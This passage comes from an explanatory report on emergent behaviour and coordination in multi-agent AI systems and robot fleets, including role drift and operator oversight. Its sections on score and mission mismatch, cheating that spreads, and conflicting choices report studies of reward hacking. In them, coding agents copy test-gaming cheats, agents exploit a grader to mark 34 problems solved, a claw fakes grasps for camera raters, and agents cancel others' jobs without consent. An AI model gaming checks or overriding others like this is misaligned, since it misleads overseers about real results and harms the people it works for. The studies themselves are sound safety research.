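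This team had a serious handicap, which Yang and Shi acknowledge. The coordinator planned without seeing the technical descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not executed exactly as written. The results are good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general. Other studies have also found problems with teamwork, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative, even when they were told to help a teammate and helping carried no penalty.

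### How errors spread

The four kinds of team that Kim and colleagues tested differ mainly in who checks whose work. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. Decentralised teams debate, centralised teams report to a coordinator, and hybrid teams do both.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
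| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. When peers or a coordinator checked the work, almost all of that difference disappeared, but the teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

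In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents in the team adopted it. When each agent passed its work to the next, the error moved along the chain one agent at a time. An error spreads faster when an agent receives it from several others. If one mention has a 30% chance of making an agent adopt the error, three independent mentions have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³).

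True information can also fail to spread. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5, the best model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. The equivalent in the warehouse search would be a fleet agreeing to enter a building when only drone B has seen the crack in its roof.

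### The Navier–Stokes proof

In the largest published example of a team at work, about 10,000 agents worked on a problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. A different model then spent 17 hours converting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

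OpenAI has published an outline of how its staff organised the work. They divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and agents could message others in their own group. They gave the groups different versions of the problem, telling some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also encouraged the groups to explore a range of approaches.

Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff responded by moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and giving them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received such help. During the effort, the staff replaced the agents' model with a version that had been trained further.

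People therefore made the reassignments that OpenAI describes. The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI does not say in its account how they divided the work, whether they had roles or leaders, or whether any changed jobs, so the proof is not evidence for or against agents choosing their own roles.

The work of OpenAI's agents is strong evidence that a large collective can find new methods with people steering it. OpenAI's staff posed the question and passed on ideas, which came from the agents' own intermediate results. The method's novelty is disputed. According to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof resembles an approach that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been developing, and Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but cannot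 rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The Euler solution is the clearer case of a new method, since OpenAI says its agents used a completely different approach from the pair's.

OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent or a smaller group, so it is unknown how much the team's size contributed. The model was also much stronger than any in the experiments on roles. OpenAI executives told Axios that the effort cost millions of dollars.

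### What carries over to robots

A software coordinator that needs more searchers can create ten more, but the mission leader in the warehouse district has only two drones. Those drones drain their batteries even while hovering, whereas an idle software agent uses almost no resources. A robot is also slow to change roles because it has to travel to its new task, and it may leave a gap behind, as C would if it left the relay.

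Dochkina's best arrangement would be hard to copy with robots for the same reason. Each agent waited for finished work before choosing a role, which is practical when the work is a page of text. If B had to finish a 20-minute survey before C could choose a task, C would waste most of its battery or the hour. The robots would have to choose based on one another's plans, and the arrangement in which agents announced their intentions scored much lower. Robots could take turns committing to tasks before setting off, but Dochkina did not test that.

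Software teams can also fail often without much harm. OpenAI could set different groups to prove and disprove the same claim, and a coding agent can discard a bad change and start again from the previous version. Ground robot A cannot find a safe route across a weakened floor by trial and error. Its plans are also harder to check. Lean can verify a finished proof, but no program can verify that a rescue plan will work when the floor's strength is unknown.

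Robots have a reason to work in teams that software agents lack, because one robot cannot be in two places. The 45% rule is therefore little help in predicting whether a second drone would be useful, and Kim and colleagues did not test robots. Their Minecraft result is more likely to apply to robots. If a robot has to clear a doorway, go through it and then deliver supplies, giving each step to a different robot adds handovers without saving time. Moonshot's way of counting time fits robots well, since a search ends only when the slowest drone has finished its area.

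In a mixed fleet, many software agents could propose ways to search the district and test each one in a simulator, where trials are easy to repeat, before any robot moved. But a large team searching for high scores is also more likely to find the simulator's faults, as the box-surfing agents did.

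## How can one test whether a behaviour was really unprogrammed?

A written rule and a learned strategy can produce exactly the same movements, so watching a fleet is not enough to tell them apart. An investigator has to compare the behaviour with what the designers wrote, then change parts of the system and see whether the behaviour persists. Some researchers doubt that even this can establish much when the agents run on language models.

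### The sceptical argument and the reply

A fleet's designers choose what its agents can do, what earns a reward, what the prompts say and what the task is. A sceptic can argue that these choices already imply the result. If a simulator rewards rescues and contains junctions where ground robot A loses time, scouting ahead is the right answer to the problem the designers set. The argument is stronger for language models, because their training data includes many descriptions of how human teams divide work.

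Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this case against the naming experiment of Ashery and colleagues, in which groups of language-model agents settled on a shared name. They point out that when two agents match, the simulation's code cuts each agent's list down to the matching name, which makes later matches more likely. They also suspect that the models had already learned how such games end. They described the game to 14 models and asked each one ten times what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how play would converge. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many predicted the convergence.

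Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, agree that contaminated training data is a serious problem, but deny that it explains their original results. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. An agent that believed this and followed its own advice would stick to the first name that worked. Different pairs would then stick to different names, and the group would never agree. Recalling a textbook ending also doesn't explain why a committed minority could overturn an established name, or why groups running one Llama model sometimes abandoned a name without such a minority.

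Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone is weak evidence of invention, since agents were rewarded for matching and the models' prior knowledge included the benefit of repeating a match. But that knowledge doesn't determine which name the agents adopt. The broader claim, that the design implies the result, is true of everything a computer does, so it cannot separate programmed from unprogrammed behaviour. The rules of chess imply every winning combination, but the people who wrote the rules did not devise those combinations. Similarly, the designers of the hide-and-seek game wrote physics that allowed box surfing without knowing it.

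Showing that a behaviour is original is harder than showing that it was unprogrammed. A language-model agent that proposes a radio chain may be repeating an idea from a firefighting manual. The chain would still be unprogrammed, because none of the fleet's designers wrote it down, but it would not be an invention. Barrie and Törnberg would want a game that language models have definitely never encountered, or strict control over the training data, before believing that the models organise themselves as people do. A mission leader usually needs less evidence, because he or she mainly needs to know whether anyone specified and tested the behaviour for this fleet.

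### Design, observation, surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with three conditions in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999). A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts. An observer who fully knows the design then describes the behaviour of the whole system in different terms. The behaviour counts as emergent if the observer still finds the link between the two descriptions non-obvious and is therefore surprised, though surprise that fades after a little thought counts for less.

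One behaviour that passes the test comes from a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. The ant repaints each cell it lands on and turns left or right depending on the colour. Eventually it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. This isn't obvious from the two turning rules. By contrast, suppose a robot follows walls because it has one program for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles. Its wall-following fails the test, since anyone who knows both programs can work out what the robot will do.

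The example fleet's radio chain is closer to the wall-following robot's behaviour. An engineer who knows the drones' relay and spacing skills could probably predict the chain. The chain would then fail the surprise test even though nobody wrote it down, so the test is stricter than this report's definition of unprogrammed behaviour.

The test also depends on who is watching. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules passed easily in 1987, when such flocking was new. By 1999, Ronald and colleagues thought one could argue that the same rules no longer passed, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, accept this dependence and include the observer in their definition. In a fleet, however, this would mean that the same manoeuvre was emergent for a new mission leader but not for an engineer familiar with it.

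As a partial remedy, Ronald and colleagues suggest writing down expectations in advance. If the engineers list before a trial what they expect drone C to do, and scouting is not on the list, they have a record that they did not foresee it. This record is more convincing than surprise afterwards, but it cannot rule out that a forgotten line of code caused the scouting.

Surprise may be more useful as a guide to how much testing a machine needs. In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001), an imaginary engineer uses artificial evolution to produce a robot that clears 72% of the litter from an office floor, but cannot fully explain how it does so. Ronald and Sipper argue that such a robot needs far more rigorous testing than a mail cart that follows a painted line, because no well-understood theory covers the robot's behaviour.

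### Removing one cause at a time

An investigator first has to rule out the possibility that a person prompted the behaviour. Moltbook, a web forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its agents soon appeared to found a religion and invent a private language. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. The software that ran the agents activated them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. A low ratio suggests that the agent was following its schedule. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give well over 1.

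Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect clue because a technical fault can make an agent post irregularly, and a person can schedule scripted posts. Investigators can judge a fleet's behaviour more reliably if they have a complete record of its operators' commands.

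They can then test the behaviour itself. The table applies six tests to C's habit of flying ahead of A.

| Test | What to do | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the code, prompts and reward | Look for a scouting rule, a "scout" role or points for staying near A | A rule or role means that a designer wrote the behaviour, and points for staying near A mean that a designer encouraged it |
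| Remove role labels | Rename "scout drone" as "drone 2" and repeat the training or the mission | If scouting stops, the label probably produced it |
| Block communication | Cut the messages between A and C | If C scouts as before, it does not need those messages |
| Swap agents | Start B where C normally starts | If B scouts, the role belongs to the position and not to one drone |
| Compare with independent agents | Train C alone, with no teammates to help | If C flies the same route, the route is not evidence of teamwork |
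| Use new random seeds | Repeat the training with different random starting points | If scouting appears once in 20 runs, it is a rare accident of training |

Only the inspection directly tests whether somebody wrote the behaviour down. The other tests show what it depends on, and a programmed behaviour can depend on the same things. *Simulating the Effect of Degraded Wireless Communications on Emergent Behavior* (Fraser, Hunjet and Szabo, 2017) describes a simulated swarm that spreads out into a regular mesh. Each machine moves away from its nearest neighbour if it is less than 60 metres away, and towards it if it is more than 70 metres away. The mesh broke down as the network lost or delayed more messages, so it depended on interaction, even though the researchers had chosen the distance rule because it forms a mesh.

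If a strategy appears in every run, a sceptic can argue that the task forced it. Changing the task helps show how much the designers contributed. For example, the robots in Ferrante and colleagues' study evolved a division of labour only when the arena had a slope.

### Measuring coordination between language models

Agents can sometimes coordinate even when their messages are blocked, because they can respond to the same feedback. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents that could not communicate. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 253, the agents cannot reach it by all picking the same number, since ten 25s make 250 and ten 26s make 260. They can reach it if seven pick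 25 and three pick 26.

To detect coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that agents provide jointly but not separately. Suppose an alarm sounds only when exactly one of two randomly set switches is on. The position of one switch is no help in predicting the alarm, but the two positions together predict it perfectly. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

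where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. If the current error provides 0.5 bits about the next one and each of the ten guesses provides 0.03, S is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, a sign of synergy. If each guess provides the same 0.1 bits, S falls to −0.5, because the formula counts the shared information ten times. A negative score therefore doesn't rule synergy out.

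Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled in two ways. The first shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. It is a swap test that needs no new experiment. The second shuffles the order of the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts coordination over time.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game and recommended a search strategy, the second also gave every agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Pooled across groups, S was above its shuffled baseline with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. Only the third prompt had a clear effect on a separate measure of how well three agents together predict the group's next error. Riedl concludes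 that this prompt turned collections of individuals into coordinated groups, though they did not solve the game significantly more often.

Some findings depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends, a measure of synergy between pairs of agents was significant for the first two prompts but not the third. When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of simple agents that search without coordinating, the measure was significant only for the third prompt.

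The wording of the third prompt also supports the sceptic's case. In it, Riedl mentioned that other agents might be guessing higher or lower and told each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl supplied the idea of complementary roles and left the agents to work out who would take which. Without personas or that instruction, the differences between agents came only from random noise and drift.

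In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome. They acknowledge that whether a behaviour qualifies depends on which parts, outcome and timescale a researcher chooses. The requirement would rule out many loose claims, but it cannot identify unprogrammed behaviour, since the alarm has a full bit of synergy even though a designer wrote its rule.

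### Specialised roles that a designer assigned

A simpler measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often two agents take each type of action. Suppose 90% of drone B's actions are searching and 10% are relaying, while C does the reverse. Their frequencies are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with an average of (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is the mean distance of the two sets of frequencies from that average. For B the distance is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. C's distance is the same, so the divergence is also about 0.53, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap.

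The divergence would be the same if an engineer had written "B searches, C relays, and each covers for the other a tenth of the time". It can also be zero when B and C do divide the labour. If B searches and C relays for the first half of the mission, and they then swap, both end up with (0.5, 0.5).

*Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Akin, Raman and colleagues, 2025) used this divergence as a "role specialisation index" for two simulated agents that had to assemble a machine. The Planner could see the whole blueprint but could not handle parts, while the Builder could handle parts but had an incomplete blueprint. The actions covered by the index were handling parts, communicating and waiting. The index reached about 0.6 for agents that learned only from the team's reward, and about 0.85 for agents that also learned from each other's successes and from how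 well their messages worked.

Akin and colleagues assigned both roles before training began. They say that they made the task unequal to encourage specialisation, and they present its degree and stability as emergent. Even if each agent chose at random among the actions open to it, the index would be about 0.19, because the Planner could never handle a part. The Builder also needed information that only the Planner had, so in any competent pair one agent would mostly talk and the other would mostly build. The gap between 0.6 and 0.85 suggests that the extra learning made the agents keep more strictly to their assigned roles. To find out whether agents would invent such roles, the researchers could give both of them the full blueprint and the ability to handle parts, remove the names "Planner" and "Builder", and repeat the training with several random seeds.

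## When does a new strategy work against the mission?

A strategy can raise a fleet's score and still make the mission go worse. Suppose a drone has 40 minutes to search a building and earns one point for every room it searches. Twenty easy rooms take 2 minutes each and hold an expected 0.01 survivors each. Two hard rooms, behind collapsed doorways, take 20 minutes each and hold an expected 0.4 survivors each. The drone has time for all the easy rooms or both hard ones. The easy rooms earn 20 points and find 0.2 survivors on average, while the hard rooms earn 2 points and find 0.8. A drone trained on this score will learn to skip the hard rooms, even though nobody programmed it to.

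The designers could instead award points for expected survivors, but the outcome would then depend on their estimates. The hard rooms are the better choice only if they hold more than 0.1 survivors each on average.

A new strategy can work against the mission when the goal itself is wrong, because the score rewards something other than the mission's purpose. A strategy can also cause harm that the score leaves out, or gradually draw an agent away from its role. Several agents can also make choices that are sensible individually but conflict with each other.

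| Failure | Example in the warehouse district | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The drone skips the hard rooms | The score rises, but a separate count of survivors found does not |
| Neglected side effect | B and C both hover near A, and their combined noise drowns out a trapped person's calls | Every task goes to plan while something that no task covers, such as the noise level, gets worse |
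| Gradual departure from a role | B, the radio relay, follows A a little further each time A reports a possible survivor | B spends less and less time relaying, and the task list shows no reassignment |
| Sensible choices that conflict | B and C both fly towards the same faint voice | Robots increasingly wait for one another or repeat one another's work |

### When the score and the mission come apart

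In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that pursued a wrong goal on a physical robot arm. The arm's task was to open the middle one of several drawers. They trained the policy in simulation with a reward from Robometer, a neural network that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. For comparison, they trained a second version using the simulator's record of whether the correct drawer had opened, then ran 120 trials of each version on the arm.

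| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before either reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Someone who looked only at the success rate would have approved the Robometer version. Most failed attempts achieve little and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. In the type of training that Luo and colleagues analyse, ideal training would multiply the original frequency of each outcome by e^(r/β), then rescale the frequencies to add up to 100%. Here r is the outcome's score and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its original behaviour. Suppose β is 1, 70% of attempts do nothing and score 0, and the other 30% score 1, half of them by opening the right drawer and half by opening the wrong one. Training would then raise the frequency of opening the right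 drawer from 15% to 27%, and that of opening the wrong drawer by the same amount.

Drones can find more and more survivors while pursuing the wrong goal, so the mission leader also needs to count specific errors, such as rooms that a drone marked as searched without entering.

Human judgement is not a complete safeguard either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated claw whose reward came from people watching through a single camera. The claw learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The paper also describes a team of agents playing StarCraft II that earned points for damaging enemies, and let the enemies' shields recover so that it could damage them again. Both the claw and the team exploited the way people had scored them, whereas the box-surfing agents exploited faulty physics.

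### Cheating that spreads

When agents can see one another's work, one agent's way of gaming a score can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and required them to report any task they could not complete.

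When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. After a teammate's cheat was accepted and recorded, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

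Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

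Warnings worked better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

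Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. A single OpenAI model accounted for about 80% of the agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. In every experiment, agents had to write code to pass an impossible test. A rescue fleet could face a similar problem if its scheduling program required a picture from inside every room, including one whose door would not open. If the program accepted a picture of the door, other agents could copy that cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In the fleet, the mapping program could check how much of the floor a drone had seen.

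According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), a less staged case occurred at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working together on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

### Harm that is nobody's task

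*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies harm that arises only when robots act together. One warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without much trouble, but several doing so at once block the way for people. Each robot's score covers only its own deliveries, so no score accounts for the blocked corridor.

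Their remedy is a central monitor that calculates a penalty for the joint harm and divides it among the robots. Apart from a tiny constant, each robot's share is proportional to ½(M + P − Pᵢ), where M is the largest possible penalty, P is the current one, and Pᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing its own actions, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. Suppose M is 10, P is 6, and one of two robots could have cut the penalty to 2 while the other could not have reduced it at all. The formula gives them weights of 7 and 5, so they receive penalties of 3.5 and 2.5. The robots then plan again, with their deliveries still taking priority.

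In a trial with two small wheeled robots, the share of states with a side effect fell from 40% to 10%. But the monitor needs a description of the harm beforehand, so it would miss the drones' noise unless somebody had thought to describe it. Because deliveries take priority, the robots would also cause a side effect whenever avoiding it made a delivery less efficient.

A team can neglect a harm even when everyone knows about it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single language-model agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One job was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so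 the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second job, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

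Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Mythos Preview did all three less often in teams. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these behaviours. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than controlling them, and on the recommender task the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

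Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Even with this remedy, one model remained 8 points behind its single-agent result on the recommender task.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, although no choice could meet both goals. An earlier study of 12 tasks, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that teams did better on business goals, so part of the difference may come from teams giving more weight to cost. Neither study included robots, but a robot fleet could easily copy the remedy. If B and C each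 report a finished strip, neither is responsible for a gap between the strips, so one agent could be assigned to find such gaps and allowed to send a drone back. Without such an agent, the mission leader can look for messages that mention a problem but lead to no new task.

### Drifting out of a role

A robot that changes roles by winning an auction leaves a record of the change. Agents can also drift from their roles in small steps, without anyone deciding that they should. The evidence for drift comes from language-model agents doing written work. *ATC* (2026) suggests that these agents drift because they read a growing record of their teammates' planning, searching and checking, while their own role descriptions stay the same. In a pilot analysis, straying from an assigned role and taking on a teammate's function were strongly correlated (r = 0.76). Some correlation is expected, because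 teammates' roles cover much of the work available to an agent that leaves its own.

The opposite error is to stick to a role too rigidly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after finding the key information, or put their role's objective ahead of the team's goal. Drone B would make this mistake if it kept relaying for A after A had returned to base.

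A mission leader can detect drift by comparing an agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. If B spends 95%, then 85%, then 70% of successive ten-minute periods relaying, it is drifting. A single reading of 70% would not show drift, because the role may always have left B some spare time.

### Sensible choices that conflict

Agents can pursue reasonable aims, keep to their roles and still interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios in which several people share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody, with teams in which each person has a separate agent. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers have more computing jobs than their shared budget can cover. The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result.

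| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so anyone judging by the total score would miss the problem unless their own job had lost results.

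Adding a team lead raised the score at every team size, and with four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator. But when agents placed group orders for food or lodging, they often ordered before reading a message about what another user needed, and letting only a lead place the order worked no better than rerunning the scenario. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

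These users had different goals, whereas a fleet has one mission leader, so the results are more relevant to several rescue services that share a charging station or a radio channel. The coordinator also received every request directly, which no agent could do in a fleet with broken radio links.

Agents with the same goal can also conflict because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services after learning that service A was working again. They could not see one another's choices. Completing eight jobs required them to split up, but in some cases all nine chose A. They would have completed more jobs, 7.29 on average, if each had randomly chosen A with 81% probability. If drones B and C run the same model and hear the same faint voice, better reasoning may not stop both from flying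 towards it. An auction would prevent this as long as the drones can exchange bids.

Vehicles in a fleet can obstruct one another without any new strategy, simply by following a designed rule. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but as a precaution they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

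Crowding can also turn a useful rule into a harmful one. In *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*, small physical robots left virtual scent marks and avoided places that already had them. The rule helped them explore, but with 324 robots, the marks merged into broad patches that trapped many of the robots. The digging robots in *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2025) jammed a tunnel only one and a half body lengths wide. The group did significantly better once the robots learned when to give up digging and when to rest, so a robot that looks idle may be helping.

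*Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* describes a measure of such conflict called interference, which reflects how much robots get in one another's way. A robot cannot calculate the whole group's interference from its own sensors. In the example fleet, the scheduling program could estimate it from the time each robot reports spending on waiting and avoiding others, but only while the radio link works.

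## How can a mission leader see what changed and why?

To judge a change, a mission leader has to know its drawbacks as well as its purpose. Suppose ground robot A stops responding and drone C leaves the radio relay to deliver supplies. The message "C: relay → supplies" would be accurate but would omit that the relay is now empty and that A may only have lost its radio link. A useful notice includes what changed, what triggered it, which roles are now empty, the expected gain, the main uncertainty and whether the fleet can still reverse the change. In the notice below, the scores come from the earlier auction and the other details are invented.

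| Item | Notice to the mission leader, 14:32 |
|---|---|
| Change | Drone C is about to leave the radio relay to deliver medical supplies to building 4. Drone B continues its survey. |
| Trigger | Ground robot A, which had the delivery, has sent no message for 3 minutes. |
| Empty roles | Radio relay. B's pictures may stop reaching the map, and B may stop receiving orders. |
| Expected gain | Supplies arrive in about 9 minutes. The fleet's score rises from 15 to 17, but the score leaves out what the relay is worth to B. |
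| Main uncertainty | A may be working normally behind a wall that blocks its radio. |
| Way back | C can return to the relay within 2 minutes until it collects the supplies at 14:36. After that, returning means abandoning the delivery. |

The scheduling program must send this notice before C moves, because C is the relay and the leader may lose contact with part of the fleet once C leaves. Most of the notice is easy to produce. A program can find empty roles by comparing the task list before and after the change, without an explanation of why the fleet made it. It can list the consequences for B only if a designer has recorded that the survey depends on the relay.

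Unprogrammed behaviour is harder to report. If C starts to scout ahead of A instead of sweeping its own strip, the task list stays the same, so a program would have to detect from C's position that nobody is sweeping the strip.

### Why a fleet is hard to read

Watching the map is a poor substitute for being notified of changes. The number of pairs of machines that might be helping or obstructing each other grows from three in a fleet of three to 780 in a fleet of 40. The map may also be out of date. If C flies at 10 metres a second and its position takes 10 seconds to reach the leader, C is 100 metres from where the map shows it. If an order takes another 10 seconds to reach C, it will be 200 metres from that position by then.

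An unfinished manoeuvre can look like a failure. When drones B and C swap areas, both areas are empty for a while, and a leader who looks at the map then may call the drones back. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, explains that people recognise group behaviour from regularities such as a shared heading or speed. Robots show few of these regularities while they are changing formation.

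People can also misjudge a group they can see clearly. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 observers simulated teams of ten robots that had to find a target area and gather there. The teams differed in speed, spacing and how long robots shared a discovery with their neighbours, and they took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish. Observers rated widely spaced teams as more competent, but the robots' speed had no detectable effect on the ratings.

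Observers' preferences between teams depended much more on how competent and friendly the robots seemed (standardised effects of 0.92 and 0.74) than on how quickly they finished (0.12). The first two figures are probably inflated, because each observer rated competence, friendliness and preference for the same team one after another. Even so, a search that looks orderly may be slow.

### Waiting before stepping in

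A group sometimes does better if its operator waits a while before giving a new command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each of 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field of 100 by 100 metres to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together.

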